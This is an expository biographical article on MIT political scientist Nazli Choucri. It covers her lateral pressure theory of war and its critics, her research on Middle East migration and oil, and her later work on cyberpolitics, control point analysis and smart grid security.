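# Nazli Choucri: From Lateral Pressure Theory to Cyberpolitics and AI Governance

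## Education, MIT career, and editorial and advisory posts

Nazli Choucri is a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she has taught since 1969. She became known for studies of why states go to war. She and Robert C. North, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed lateral pressure theory, which traces international conflict to the tendency of growing states to extend their activities and influence beyond their established boundaries. She later turned to the politics of the environment and then to the internet, and since 2018 she has helped write proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) with the Boston Global Forum, a think tank. New America, a research institute in Washington, describes her field as three "spaces" of twenty-first-century politics: the traditional geopolitical arena, the natural environment and cyberspace.

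Choucri, whose degrees are all in the social sciences, came to AI through her study of war and power. She and North derived the behaviour of states from population, resources and technology, so a technology that changed what states could do to each other fell within her subject from the start. In a 2019 book with the computer scientist David D. Clark, she argued that the internet changes much faster than the tools for regulating it. In her 2022 paper on ethics in AI, she made nearly the same complaint about AI, where innovation moves faster than most people's understanding of the technology and its consequences. Abstracts of both are in *Works of Nazli Choucri*, MIT's online collection of her writings.

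Choucri took her BA at the American University in Cairo and her MA and PhD in political science at Stanford. Her first post was as an assistant professor at Queen's University in Ontario, from 1967 to 1969. She also returned to Stanford as a research associate in the summers of 1968 to 1970. MIT hired her as an assistant professor in 1969 and promoted her to associate professor in 1972 and full professor in 1978. These dates, and those of most of her other posts, come from her own CV.

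The summers at Stanford kept her close to North, who seems to have influenced more than one student. Another scholar, in an essay for H-Diplo (2020), a network for diplomatic historians, names him as the strongest influence among the professors there in the early 1960s. Choucri contributed *The reality of theory* (1989), an essay of reflection and reassessment, to a volume of autobiographical pieces by thirty-four scholars of world politics.

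### Quantitative international relations in the 1960s

When Choucri was a student, most people who studied war were either diplomatic historians or theorists. The historians read dispatches, memoirs and cabinet minutes to work out who had decided what, and they explained one war at a time. The theorists argued in general terms about law, power or human nature, and used history to illustrate their points.

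*The Great Masquerade*, a paper on the history of the field, describes the older theoretical work as a mixture of description and normative argument. Scholars such as Quincy Wright and Pitman Potter recommended international institutions, international law and an informed public opinion. The journalist Walter Lippmann thought the faith in public opinion naïve, the historian E. H. Carr thought the whole approach overlooked power, and the Second World War seemed to prove them right. In 1948 Hans Morgenthau gave the field a new direction with a theory centred on the pursuit of power. But he provided no unit for measuring power, and it was hard to say what evidence would count against his theory.

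Quantitative scholars wanted claims that evidence could disprove. They broke a general statement, such as "arms races lead to war", into variables and chose a measure for each, such as military spending or the number of violent incidents. They collected figures by year or by country, then used statistics to estimate how closely the variables moved together after allowing for other influences. A historian of July 1914 wants to know why the German government acted as it did that month, while a quantitative scholar wants to know whether forty years of growth and expansion had already made a war among the great powers likely. The quantitative approach leaves out much, including most of what the people concerned said and intended.

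Choucri's first articles show the approach on a small scale. In 1969 she published two studies of nonalignment, the policy of staying out of both Cold War blocs, in India, Egypt and Indonesia during the 1950s and early 1960s. In one, she examined how consistent official policy, national leaders' attitudes and actual behaviour were with one another. In the other, she looked for the perceptions behind the policy, with help from Stanford's computer centre. She conceded in the second study that a model containing only major powers and nonaligned states was too simple for the real world, but she kept it because she considered a sparse model more useful for systematic analysis than an intricate, more realistic one. This was a reasonable position, and she continued to act on it for the rest of her career.

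Three years later she and North stated the aim of their research. Scholars had blamed war on aggressive instincts, population growth, imperialism, arms and many other factors, they wrote, and most of these were probably relevant. The problem was to find out "which variables are contributing most to international violence and in what proportion", in the words of an abstract in MIT's *Theory Development & Empirical Analysis*, a collection of her theoretical papers. The question of proportion was new. A narrative history can list five causes of a war, but it cannot show that one contributed twice as much as another.

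Almond and Genco (1977) doubted that politics could be studied this way. In *Clouds, Clocks, and the Study of Politics*, they argued that political science had adopted the agenda of the natural sciences just as some philosophers, psychologists and economists were starting to doubt it. Their title comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who contrasted clocks, which are regular and predictable, with clouds, which are neither. If politics is at all cloudlike, a relationship estimated on one period may not hold in the next.

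Choucri knew some of the difficulties firsthand. In a 1978 chapter on econometrics, the statistical methods economists use, she wrote that economists appeared to know far more about markets and business cycles than political analysts knew about arms races or alliances. Political scientists were therefore borrowing the methods without the theory that made them reliable, and applying them to small samples.

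In *Forecasting in international relations*, Choucri (1974) distinguished forecasts by whether they started from a structure, a probability, a preference or a trend, with trends by far the most common. Forecasts could cover the distant future, the near future, or past years whose outcomes were already known. Forecasting past years lets a researcher compare the forecast with data immediately instead of waiting decades. For policy, she wanted forecasters to identify which parts of a system a government could manipulate, at what cost, and where the system was most sensitive.

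### Migrant workers and the price of oil

At MIT, Choucri took up a second field of research, the economies of the Middle East. She was associate director of the Technology and Development Program from 1976 to 2012 and head of the Middle East Program from 1985 to 2009. The work brought her into contact with governments, as when she and M. Zaki Shafei collaborated with Egypt's state oil corporation and its ministries of planning and of petroleum on a 1983 study of the country's petroleum and natural gas.

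After oil prices rose in 1973, several Arab states grew rich faster than they could find workers, and Egyptians went abroad to fill the jobs. In a 1977 article, Choucri argued that this migration might come to dominate regional politics, and that existing migration policies could be counterproductive for every country involved. She also pointed out that nobody knew how large the migration was, because records were scarce, reports conflicted, and governments had political reasons to misstate the numbers.

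Choucri and the economists Richard S. Eckaus and Amr Mohie-Eldine estimated that at least one million Egyptians were abroad in 1978. The most comprehensive survey of the time had put the number at about 400,000, using 1975 figures, while the Egyptian government put it at 1.2 million. Some of the gap must reflect growth between 1975 and 1978, but much of it is uncertainty. Choucri and the two economists were more certain about the effects. They wrote in their report that the departure of construction workers was strongly affecting Egypt's building industry and its wider economy, and that the country needed policies to make the benefits exceed the costs.

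Remittances were as hard to count as the migrants who sent them. *Egyptian Labor Abroad*, from MERIP, a research group on the Middle East, put them at $2 billion for Egypt in 1979, as much as the country earned that year from cotton exports, the Suez Canal, tourism and Aswan combined. Choucri (1986), in *The hidden economy*, used Egypt and Sudan to show that most remittances travelled through informal channels, some of them illegal. Together these transactions formed an economy large enough to influence exchange rates and the supply of foreign currency, so a finance ministry that looked only at bank transfers would misjudge both. Choucri acknowledged that her own findings were limited because a hidden economy is hard to observe and even harder to measure.

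A companion article from the same year, *Asians in the Arab world*, extended the argument to the countries that received the workers, which needed labour as well as oil money to build. Choucri wrote that, ten years after the first oil price rises, many of the bottlenecks in the region's growth came directly from the flow of labour across borders.

Her work on oil began from the view that economists had misdescribed the energy problem. In a mid-1970s book on petroleum with Vincent Ferraro, she called the problem "basically a political one", a matter of who controls the transactions, who makes the rules, and who gains or loses by them. *International Energy Futures* (1981), written with David Scott Ross, turned that view into a computer model, the International Petroleum Exchange. The model used system dynamics, a method that simulates step by step how quantities that feed back on one another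 change over time.

The model was distinctive for including a variable for "strategic vulnerability", which both affected dealings between producers and consumers and was affected by them. For instance, an importing country that feels exposed may look for other suppliers, which changes the market and, in turn, how exposed the country is. A model of price and quantity alone would leave out this feedback. Christopher Joyner, reviewing the book in the *American Political Science Review*, praised its research design, and MIT's abstract describes the book's assessment of the model's predictive powers as tentative. Choucri also wrote about the subject outside academic journals, publishing a piece in *The Christian Science Monitor* in November 1979 under the headline "…and OPEC is justified".

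### Journals, committees and honours

From 1994 to 2000, Choucri edited the *International Political Science Review*, the journal of the International Political Science Association. In her last year as editor, she devoted an issue to "CyberPolitics in International Relations" and wrote a long introduction, twelve years before her book of almost the same title. From 2012 to 2016, she sat on the editorial board of the *American Political Science Review*, the main political science journal in the United States.

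Between 1990 and 1992 Choucri advised Maurice Strong, secretary-general of the United Nations Conference on Environment and Development, the "Earth Summit" in Rio de Janeiro. While in that role, she wrote a 1991 paper on the conditions under which states could coordinate their responses to climate change and the principles they might follow in managing the global environment. In 1993 she became founding editor of an MIT Press series on global environmental accords. Its first volume was her collection *Global Accord*, fifteen essays on how nations can deal with ecological damage that crosses borders. Strong was among the contributors.

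Two other posts suited her interest in systems whose parts interact. She served on the science board of the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research centre in New Mexico, from 1995 to 2001 and again from 2012 to 2018. The board advises the institute on its research direction. From 2009 to 2014 she chaired the scientific advisory committee of Management of Social Transformations (MOST), the UNESCO programme that tries to apply social science to government policy.

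In 2016, the International Studies Association's section for political demography and geography gave her what her CV calls its Distinguished Scholar Award. Many colleagues know her first for her work on population. Other biographies use different wording for both the award and her title at MOST. The American Association for the Advancement of Science elected her a fellow in 2020.

Choucri joined the Boston Global Forum in 2017 according to one CV (Choucri, 2019) and in 2018 according to a later one. The staff list of MIT's *Department of Political Science* currently includes her among the professors, as "Professor Post-Tenure of Political Science", and lists the emeriti separately. She also belongs to MIT's Institute for Data, Systems, and Society.

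She remains active in MIT politics. The MIT Faculty Newsletter (2026) listed her in its May/June issue as vice-chair of its twelve-member editorial board and one of five members of the subcommittee for that issue. In its editorial, the board warned that MIT was under strain from immigration policy, rising costs, doubts about federal research money and falling public trust. The board also criticised the university's culture, where many faculty members report censoring themselves.

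## Lateral pressure theory and the causes of war

Lateral pressure is the tendency to expand beyond established boundaries, and it can come from firms and other entities as well as states. The theory starts from population, technology and natural resources, which Choucri and North called the master variables. The rest of the theory derives from how these three grow and combine, according to *Globalization & International Relations*, a page of the Global System for Sustainable Development (GSSD), the web-based knowledge network that Choucri directs at MIT. Choucri and Agarwal (2017), in their research survey *The Theory of Lateral Pressure*, include expansion for economic, political, military, scientific and religious purposes, such as building a naval base or a mission school abroad.

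### How growth leads to conflict

A growing population needs more food, fuel and materials. Advancing technology increases these needs, because industry uses up resources faster and people in advanced economies expect more goods and services. Technology can also relieve scarcity, for instance by making poor ores worth mining, so the argument only works if technology usually adds more to demand than it does to supply.

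A country that cannot meet its demands at home looks abroad. How far it gets depends on its specialised capabilities, such as its armed forces, merchant ships, airlines and trading companies. A poor and crowded country may have great needs and little ability to meet them abroad. Stronger states are then more likely to push into it than it is to push into them.

A state that expands abroad will probably have peaceful dealings there if it meets little resistance. Interests collide when several states expand into the same region, or when the people already there put up barriers. Governments then have a reason to arm and look for allies, and their rivals do the same. Violence becomes likely when states have many such collisions while their arms race and mutual hostility are getting worse.

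Three political scientists at the University of Missouri–St. Louis, Pearson, Rudd and Baumann (1978), in *Critical Analysis of Two System Level Approaches to the Study of War*, condensed the first half of this argument into two equations:

ΔDemands = (ΔPopulation × ΔTechnology) ÷ ΔResources

ΔLateral pressure = ΔDemands × ΔSpecialised capabilities

The symbol Δ stands for change. It can be read as the new level divided by the starting level, but not as a plain difference, because a country whose resources stayed the same would then have a zero in the denominator. Suppose that over a generation a country's population and resources each grow by a fifth and its technology improves by half. Demands then rise to 1.2 × 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.5 times what they were. If the country also doubles its navy and merchant fleet, lateral pressure triples. Because the terms multiply, a bigger navy adds more pressure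 in a fast-growing country than in a stagnant one.

By the early 1970s, neither North's research project at Stanford nor the Correlates of War project at the University of Michigan had found a direct link between population density and war. Lateral pressure theory may help to explain this. If population acts only in combination with technology and resources, there is no reason to expect a direct link. But the result would be the same if population did not matter.

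Pearson and colleagues doubted that anyone could measure demands in this way. Population divided by land area gives people per acre, which is easy to understand. But if population is first multiplied by steel production per person, the result is tons of steel per acre, and they asked whether that figure reflects the demands on a government at all. The question is a good one, because steel per acre is a reasonable guide to how industrial and crowded a country is, but two governments with the same figure may face very different pressures.

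North directed the Stanford project and was the senior partner, but he and Choucri co-wrote their main studies, so it is hard to say who contributed which idea. They were still working on the theory together in 1989, when they published the chapter *Lateral pressure in international relations* in a handbook of war studies. North also wrote his own book in this line of research, *War, Peace, Survival* (1990), while Choucri applied the theory to environmental politics and eventually cyberspace.

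### The great powers from 1870 to 1914

The First World War was their main test case. In a tentative first report, *Background conditions to the outbreak of the First World War*, Choucri and North (1968) compared the attributes and capabilities of the major European states from 1870 to 1914. They were interested in the conditions behind a war that few people had expected, and did not want to reopen the argument about war guilt or improve on historians such as Sidney Fay and Luigi Albertini. In 1914, a Balkan dispute grew into a European war within six weeks, at a time when some observers thought relations between the powers could hardly be better.

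Choucri and North (1972) followed with a longer article, *Dynamics of international conflict*, in the journal *World Politics*. They explained that it was hard to say how much each cause of war contributes because the causes affect one another, often in several directions at once. A researcher therefore cannot study them one by one and add up the results.

The full study came three years later. Choucri and North (1975), in *Nations in conflict*, combined a history of the great powers with an econometric model of their behaviour over the same forty-five years. By 1914 these powers had formed two blocs, the Triple Entente of France, Russia and Britain and the Triple Alliance of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy. Choucri and North spent seven chapters on the history, including the naval race between Britain and Germany and the Balkan wars, before they turned to the statistics. They then took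 five outcomes in turn, with a chapter on each:

1. Expansion, for which they used the area of a state's colonies.
2. The intensity of "intersections", meaning collisions between the interests of expanding states.
3. Military expenditure.
4. Alliances.
5. Violent behaviour towards other states.

The five outcomes follow the order of the theory, but each can also affect the others, which makes their effects hard to separate. For example, a simple regression of British military spending on German military spending treats the German figure as given, even though part of it was a response to British shipbuilding. The estimated effect of German spending would then include some influence that began in Britain.

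Simultaneous equations are the usual remedy. The researcher writes an equation for each side and looks for something that moved German spending without directly affecting Britain's, perhaps the growth of German tax revenue. The estimate for Britain then uses only the part of German spending that follows tax revenue. The method's weakness is that its results depend on which variables the researcher treats as outside the loop, and reasonable people can disagree about that. Choucri and North devoted one appendix to alternative ways of estimating the model and another to the problems in their data, and they included a chapter of critical assessment near the end.

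Even so, some of their measures are open to question. Colonial area is a sensible measure of expansion for Britain or France in this period. It works much less well for Austria-Hungary, which had almost no overseas colonies and whose quarrel with Serbia set off the war.

The book's boldest claim is that the conflict spiral its equations describe "almost inevitably, results in war", as the abstract puts it. A study of this period probably cannot establish that. Every great power in Europe was at war by 1915, so the study contains no group of powers that went through the same spiral and avoided war.

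Pearson and colleagues made the related objection that Choucri and North had tested the theory mainly on competition between major powers, which have the most technology and the largest capabilities. They argued that a proper test had to include small states as well as large ones, and years without wars or disputes as well as years with them. This objection weakens the claim about inevitability more than the rest of the model. Colonial area and military budgets changed a good deal over forty-five years, so the equations for them had plenty of variation to explain.

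### A test on ten Asian states

Pearson and colleagues carried out such a test themselves. They chose ten states close enough to reach one another with their armed forces: the Soviet Union, China, India, Turkey, Iran, Pakistan, Afghanistan, Burma, Thailand and Nepal. For each year from 1950 to 1970, they recorded every new dispute and armed clash. They also calculated each state's lateral pressure with a simpler formula than the original, using energy consumption to represent technology, land area to represent resources, and the number of military personnel to represent specialised capabilities.

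At first sight the results favoured the theory. States involved in clashes within the region had an average score of about 65,000 (in arbitrary units), against 37,000 for states in disputes and 16,000 for states at peace. The order was the same when the researchers replaced the number of soldiers with military spending or with trade per person.

But the theory is about growth, and growth explained little. Year-to-year changes in the size of the armed forces explained about 6 per cent of the variation in the change in disputes, and changes in demands explained less than 1 per cent. When the researchers measured growth over two years, pressure had risen faster in the disputing states than in the others in only four years out of eight, and China was responsible for two of those four. They concluded that a state's power mattered more than how fast its power or lateral pressure was growing.

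Even the favourable result is weaker than it looks, because the main score includes the number of soldiers, and states with large armies are more likely to be in armed clashes whatever the reason. In a regression on yearly levels, the number of soldiers alone accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in disputes, while the formula for demands accounted for only 4 per cent. Pearson and colleagues suggested that armies might grow in response to a threat as well as help to create one, citing research on the Middle East in which one state's hostility largely depended on the hostility of others.

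However, the test put the theory at a disadvantage. Choucri and North had described pressures that build up over decades, and a change over one or two years may be mostly noise. Land area hardly changes, so the formula could not show when a country was running short of oil or water. It also left out the feedback between rivals, which Choucri and North had modeled with simultaneous equations. Pearson and colleagues acknowledged that their measures were imperfect, and that small states living beside major powers might behave differently from the great powers of 1914. The theory does not seem to have passed this test, but a better test might have given a different result.

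### Leaders and domestic politics

Another objection, from Pearson and colleagues, does not depend on measurement. They pointed out that a large merchant fleet, or any other specialised capability, can give a state enough influence to make war unnecessary. Their example was Japan in 1941, which badly needed resources. Four decades of Japanese and American expansion may have put the two countries on a collision course. But if Roosevelt had dropped his objections to Japanese policy in China, or if Japan had built its sphere of influence by economic means, the two countries might have settled their differences peacefully. Choucri and North did not specify what allows a leader to see and take such alternatives.

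The political scientist Jack Levy made a similar complaint about theories of war in general in *Domestic Politics and War* (1988). He wrote that even the most notable recent attempts to combine several levels of explanation, including Choucri and North's, mostly ignored domestic politics altogether. Lateral pressure begins inside the state, but the theory traces it to growth in population, production and needs, and leaves out elections, parties, quarrels between ministries and generals with plans of their own. Under the theory, two countries with the same population, technology and resources would have the same lateral pressure, even if only one had a parliament that could refuse to pay for a navy.

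Choucri has since given decisions some role in the theory. In a 2016 working-paper version of the survey, she wrote that the path from expansion to violence is "contingent on the actors' intents, capabilities, and activities". This qualification is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with a spiral that leads almost inevitably to war. It also reduces what the theory can explain by itself. If intentions determine whether a collision of interests becomes violent, explaining a war also requires a theory of intentions, which the master variables do not provide.

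Lateral pressure theory is probably easiest to defend as an account of long-term change. It explains how governments came to face dangerous choices more plausibly than it explains what they chose. Population figures cannot explain the decisions made in the six weeks before the First World War, but those decisions do not explain why the powers had already built such large armies and joined opposing alliances.

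### Simulation and the study of Japan

Choucri began building simulation models before *Nations in Conflict* appeared. She worked on them in 1971 and 1972 with Dennis Meadows, who directed the *Limits to Growth* project at MIT. *Nations in Conflict* includes a chapter on simulating international processes. Later models used system dynamics, which she also used for her petroleum model, to follow the growth and expansion of states from the 1970s to the end of the twentieth century.

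Simulation let Choucri change an assumption, such as how fast a population grows, and watch the effects build up over several decades, instead of estimating relationships from past data. The results are only as good as the assumptions, and a simulation can run even when nobody has tested the relationships it uses.

The next large historical study was *The Challenge of Japan Before World War II and After* (1992), by Choucri, North and Susumu Yamakage. It followed Japan for more than a century, through both world wars, whereas *Nations in Conflict* had compared several powers over forty-five years. Japan was a good choice because its large population and shortage of raw materials should, according to the theory, create strong pressure to expand. Japan did expand, by conquest until 1945 and mainly by trade afterwards.

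Japan still needed foreign resources and remained active abroad after its defeat, as Choucri and North would expect. But growth and scarcity cannot explain why it sent soldiers to get resources in the 1930s and sold cars to pay for them in the 1970s. Explaining that change requires the defeat itself, the new constitution, the American alliance and open markets. Pearson and colleagues had raised much the same point about 1941.

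### Profiles of states

In later work, Choucri and North also sorted countries into six groups, one for each possible ranking of the three master variables by relative size. The table uses the definitions and some of the countries from Choucri's slides for MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sustainable Development* (2009).

| Group | Order of the master variables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | Resources > population > technology | Brazil, Algeria, Iran |
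| II | Population > resources > technology | China, India, Egypt |
| III | Population > technology > resources | Turkey, Thailand, Poland |
| IV | Resources > technology > population | Canada, Australia, Saudi Arabia |
| V | Technology > resources > population | United States, Norway, Sweden |
| VI | Technology > population > resources | Japan, Germany, United Kingdom |

(The slides appear to have the countries of groups III and IV the wrong way round, and the table follows the definitions.)

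A country's share of the world total is a convenient common scale for comparing people with land or machines. In 2009 Japan had about 2 per cent of the world's people, a quarter of 1 per cent of its land, and nearly 9 per cent of its economic output, which can serve as a rough stand-in for technology. Japan therefore ranks highest in technology, then population, then resources, which places it in group VI.

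A profile describes the balance between the three variables but does not measure their size. Malta and the Seychelles are in group VI with Japan and Germany, though nobody expects them to behave the same way, and China shares group II with the Gambia. So a profile may suggest what a country is likely to look for abroad, but judging how much pressure it can exert also requires knowing how big it is.

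The boundaries between groups are also a problem, because a country with nearly equal shares of the world's people and land could move from group I to group II after a single census, although nothing important about it had changed. *Profiles of states as fuzzy sets* (Wickboldt and Choucri, 2006) addressed this with fuzzy sets, which allow a country to belong mostly to one group and partly to another. A researcher can then follow the country as it moves gradually between them. Wickboldt and Choucri also hoped the method might make it possible to spot conflict-prone combinations of states before a conflict escalated, but a reliable warning would need more than profiles, for the reasons that Pearson and colleagues gave in 1978.

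Choucri and Agarwal divide the quantitative research into six phases. The early phases were about war. Later, Choucri used the theory to study which features of states drive their greenhouse gas emissions and to organise knowledge about sustainable development. The most recent phase is about cyberspace, where a state can extend its influence abroad without sending ships or soldiers.

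## Cyberspace as a subject of international relations

Choucri built internet tools well before she wrote a book about the internet's politics. In the 1990s she set up GSSD, a knowledge base and network for people who work on sustainability problems. She later extended it to cyberspace with a second system, the Cyber System for Strategy and Decision, which holds searchable abstracts with subject tags and links to the original sources. The tags let someone interested in undersea cables find what engineers, lawyers and economists have written about them without knowing each field's vocabulary.

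In *Introduction*, the opening essay of her journal issue on cyberpolitics, Choucri (2000) asked how such networks would affect politics. She described three converging trends: globalisation, worldwide electronic connectivity, and the sharing of knowledge over networks, which was GSSD's purpose. She thought these trends were making knowledge more important in power politics, and that political scientists might even have to rethink basic concepts such as power, representation and accountability.

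In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates launched the Minerva Initiative, a US Defense Department programme that funded university social science on regions that mattered to American strategy. It paid for Explorations in Cyber International Relations (ECIR), the MIT–Harvard project that Choucri led from 2009 to 2014. In *Lost in Cyberspace*, Choucri and Goldsmith (2012) described a team of fifteen faculty members and senior researchers from political science, management, computer science, government and law. They included Joseph Nye, the political scientist who coined the term "soft power", and Clark, who led the development of the internet's architecture in the 1980s.

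In *The Final Report*, Choucri (2015) wrote that ECIR's main goal was to increase "the capacity of the nation" to deal with cyber policy, and she listed relevance to the Defense Department as a requirement for all the research. This is probably one reason the team spent so much effort on threats and control and rather little on, for instance, trade. A team with a different sponsor might have emphasized different topics, though that does not make the results wrong.

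### Cyberpolitics and the territorial state

In her 2012 book, *Cyberpolitics in International Relations*, Choucri argued that cyberspace had moved from low politics (routine background matters) to high politics (national security and the core institutions of the state). She used the familiar definition of politics as the contest over who gets what, when and how. Cyberpolitics was the same contest in a virtual space, which she called "a new arena of human interaction" in Exploring Geopolitics' *Introducing Nazli Choucri*. It includes politics that people conduct through cyberspace, such as an online protest, and politics about cyberspace, such as a dispute over who assigns domain names.

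Most theories of international relations assume that states have borders, can identify one another, and have some time to respond. Choucri listed seven features of cyberspace that challenge those assumptions.

| Feature | Effect |
|---|---|
| Temporality | Actions take effect almost instantly |
| Physicality | Distance and location constrain people less |
| Permeation | Activity penetrates borders and jurisdictions |
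| Fluidity | Arrangements keep shifting |
| Participation | Activism and political expression face fewer barriers |
| Attribution | Actors can hide who they are and what they did |
| Accountability | Actors can bypass the usual mechanisms of responsibility |

Stuxnet, a piece of malicious software that reportedly damaged Iran's uranium enrichment facilities, shows several of these at once. It infected computers running Windows and searched them for industrial control systems, the software that runs machinery. Investigators first saw it spreading in early 2010 but traced it back to about June 2009, so it may have been at work for months before anyone noticed. Iran would have noticed an air raid on the same facilities within minutes and would probably have known whose aircraft were involved. Iran's chief nuclear negotiator blamed the United States for Stuxnet, and Israeli officials hinted that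 their country was involved, but in 2012 Choucri and Goldsmith still described the software's origin as disputed.

Deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, is harder when a government cannot tell who attacked it and so does not know whom to threaten. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each knew who the other was, had similar capabilities and wanted to avoid escalation. Choucri and Goldsmith concluded that Cold War strategies would not transfer easily to cyberspace.

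But Stuxnet is a poor example of some of the other features. Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, thought that only a team with a state's support could have carried out the attack, so it is weak evidence of lower barriers to participation. The target was in a particular country, and observers quickly narrowed the suspects to two governments by asking who would want to damage it. In *International Cyberpolitics*, a survey of the field, Banta (2020) noted that scholars increasingly think the attribution problem is less serious than people had believed.

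The 2007 attacks on Estonia are a closer fit. The attackers overwhelmed the websites of public agencies, banks and media companies. Some Estonian officials blamed Russia, but nobody proved it. Even in this case, part of the response was traditional, because NATO, a military alliance of territorial states, set up a cyber defence centre in Estonia.

### Lateral pressure without ships

Choucri still starts from lateral pressure to explain how states behave in cyberspace, but states, companies and activist groups can now reach into other countries through networks. Her 2012 book sorts states into the six profiles from her earlier work and compares them on measures such as GDP per capita and life expectancy.

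Mark Thomas, then an economics student at Harvard, thought this was the weak part of the book. In *Book Review*, he complained that Choucri analysed trends in cyberpolitics with the secondary measures and made little use of the profiles (Thomas 2013). For example, she found that effective online government was associated with higher GDP per capita but not with greater government stability. The finding is interesting, but a researcher could reach it without lateral pressure theory.

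Cheap access is also a problem for the theory. If a few people with laptops can disrupt a bank abroad, their country's population and resources explain very little about them. The theory may still help explain states that build large cyber forces, since those need money and engineers. It explains much less about WikiLeaks, which Choucri and Goldsmith named as one of the new actors that test a state-centred view of the world.

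Thomas preferred the book's framework, which examines cyberspace at four levels. Individuals gain a voice and anonymity, while states try to regulate cyberspace with methods they designed for physical territory. At the international level, non-state organisations gain power and the internet becomes less centred on the United States. At the global level, Choucri compared the internet to the natural environment, which people also share and could damage. Thomas found the coverage thorough but noted that Choucri avoided strong conclusions.

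### Layers, levels and control points

Clark offered a second way to divide the subject, separating the internet into a physical layer of cables and equipment, a logical layer of protocols and addresses, an information layer of content, and the people who use it. In their 2019 book, *International Relations in the Cyber Age*, he and Choucri combined these four layers with the four levels of international politics in a grid of sixteen boxes. For each box, a researcher can ask who acts there and under what rules.

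Undersea cables, which are part of the physical layer, carry about 95 per cent of American international internet and phone traffic, according to a paper by ECIR researchers abstracted in MIT's *CyberPolitics & International Relations*. Many of the cables run close together, around New York and New Jersey or near the Suez Canal, so a government that wants to protect this traffic has to plan for anchors and earthquakes as well as hackers.

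The layers are harder to apply to attacks. ECIR reanalysed a set of cyber conflicts collected by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and recorded which layers each attacker had targeted. In the "Cuckoo's Egg" case of the 1980s, a hacker named Hess got into American computers. The team placed this case in the physical layer because the data he reached was stored on hardware, but it placed later espionage by Dutch and British hackers in the information layer. All data is stored on hardware, so the two decisions are hard to reconcile, and a count of attacks by layer would depend heavily on who classified them.

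Control point analysis works better because it follows a single action from beginning to end. In *Control point analysis*, Clark (2012) observed that governments mostly influence the internet indirectly, using laws, purchases, research money and technical standards to affect the companies and organisations that control it directly. He therefore wanted to know who these were, what options they had and how others could influence them.

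One of ECIR's cases was fetching a web page in China. In simplified form, the request passes these points:

1. The user's device and browser, whose makers can block a site or warn against it.
2. The access provider, which can refuse the connection or record what the user does.
3. The domain name system, which turns the name of a site into a numerical address. Whoever runs the server that answers can return a false address or none.
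4. The networks along the route, which can inspect the traffic and discard it.
5. The host of the page, which can take it down or turn away visitors from certain countries.

The Chinese government can give orders to an access provider in Shanghai, but it usually cannot make a host in California delete a page, so it filters foreign traffic with the Great Firewall. It also requires internet users to register under their real names, which makes them easier to punish for what they read or write. In the United States, a request for a web page passes through the same points, but private companies make more of the decisions.

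Clark also applied the method to Google, which can exert control at several points through its browser, search engine and name servers. But Google needed Beijing's permission to operate in China. In 2010, after an apparently Chinese attempt to steal its data, the company refused to keep censoring its search results there, and its China site temporarily shut down.

A list of control points does not measure how much each one matters. A name server has little power over a user who can switch to another, while a user with only one access provider cannot avoid it. Still, the method replaces a vague question about who controls the internet with several that an engineer can answer. The findings surprised Choucri because they did not match what she knew about politics and power. "The Internet has a lot of autonomy low down in the hierarchy," she said in MIT News' *Modeling cyberspace control worldwide*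 in 2014.

### The co-evolution dilemma

Control point analysis describes the internet at one time, but cyberspace and international relations keep changing each other, and cyberspace changes much faster than the institutions that might govern it. Choucri and Clark call this problem the co-evolution dilemma. In *Who controls cyberspace?* (2013), they warned that the resulting collisions of law, policy and practice had "barely been identified".

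The Council of Europe, for example, adopted its Convention on Cybercrime in 2001, and the convention took effect in the United States in 2007. By 2012, 32 states had ratified it, but China and Russia had not signed it. Over the same eleven years, social media and smartphones changed what most people did online.

"Dilemma" describes a government's choice of when to act better than it describes a difference in speed. If the government writes rules early, they may not suit the technology by the time they take effect, but if it waits, companies will have settled the matter themselves. The idea is plausible but hard to test, because it is unclear what unit would measure the speed of both a technology and a treaty.

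### What scholars had written, and how the parts depend on each other

Academic research was also slow to respond. In *The role of cyberspace in international relations* (2012), Reardon and Choucri searched 26 leading policy, international relations and political science journals for all articles on cyberspace and information technology published between 2001 and 2010. (ECIR's final report puts the number of journals at eight.) They found 49, an average of about one per journal every five years, and most were in the policy journals. They sorted the articles into five subjects: global civil society, governance, economic development, the effects on authoritarian regimes, and security.

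The count shows that the main journals neglected the subject, though law reviews and specialist journals on the internet may have covered it better. A recurring theme in the 49 articles was how to define the subject. Another ECIR study suggests why that was difficult. Stuart Madnick of MIT's Sloan School of Management, Choucri and two colleagues used a program to map related terms from the keywords of published papers, starting once from "cyberspace" and once from "cyber space". They expected nearly identical maps but got quite different ones, perhaps because different groups of researchers preferred different spellings.

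Chintan Vaishnav, Choucri and Clark took another approach in a 2012 paper, using a dependency structure matrix. Engineers use these square tables to record which parts of a system depend on which others. A 1 means that the item in the row depends directly on the item in the column. Suppose that a hospital's website relies on a domain-name company, and that this company relies on a power supplier in its own city:

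| | Hospital | Name company | Power supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospital** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Name company** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Power supplier** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying this matrix by itself gives a matrix with a single 1, in the hospital's row and the power supplier's column. This means the hospital depends indirectly on the power supplier, a company it may never have heard of. Anyone can see such a dependency among three items, but finding it among a hundred requires the arithmetic.

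Vaishnav, Choucri and Clark listed the important actors in cyberspace and in international relations, along with each actor's core functions, and recorded in a matrix how the functions depended on one another. They looked for patterns in the matrix and found actors with very different roles and capabilities who relied on each other in several ways. They then used matrix calculations to show that some functions mattered more than others, and that an actor's location and economic status affected its influence.

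The finding about location is the most interesting, because the paper opens with the claim that the internet had "shattered" old assumptions about state dominance and geographical boundaries. If location still affects influence, the assumption about geography has survived at least in part. The matrix depends on the researchers' judgement of what counts as a core function or a dependency, so another team could fill it in differently.

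### Turning security guidelines into data

Choucri used the same kind of matrix for a more practical purpose in a project on the smart grid, an electricity network in which computers exchange information to manage the supply. The National Security Agency (NSA) funded the project from January 2018 to January 2023. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, had published guidelines for securing the smart grid. The guidelines and NIST's model of the grid came to more than 600 pages.

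She complained that text presents things in sequence, although the parts of a grid affect each other in many directions, and that a rule in one document may concern a component that another document describes. She and Gaurav Agarwal, the project's lead researcher, thought organisations usually ended up treating the checklist as an end in itself, so a utility could complete one without knowing which failure would spread furthest.

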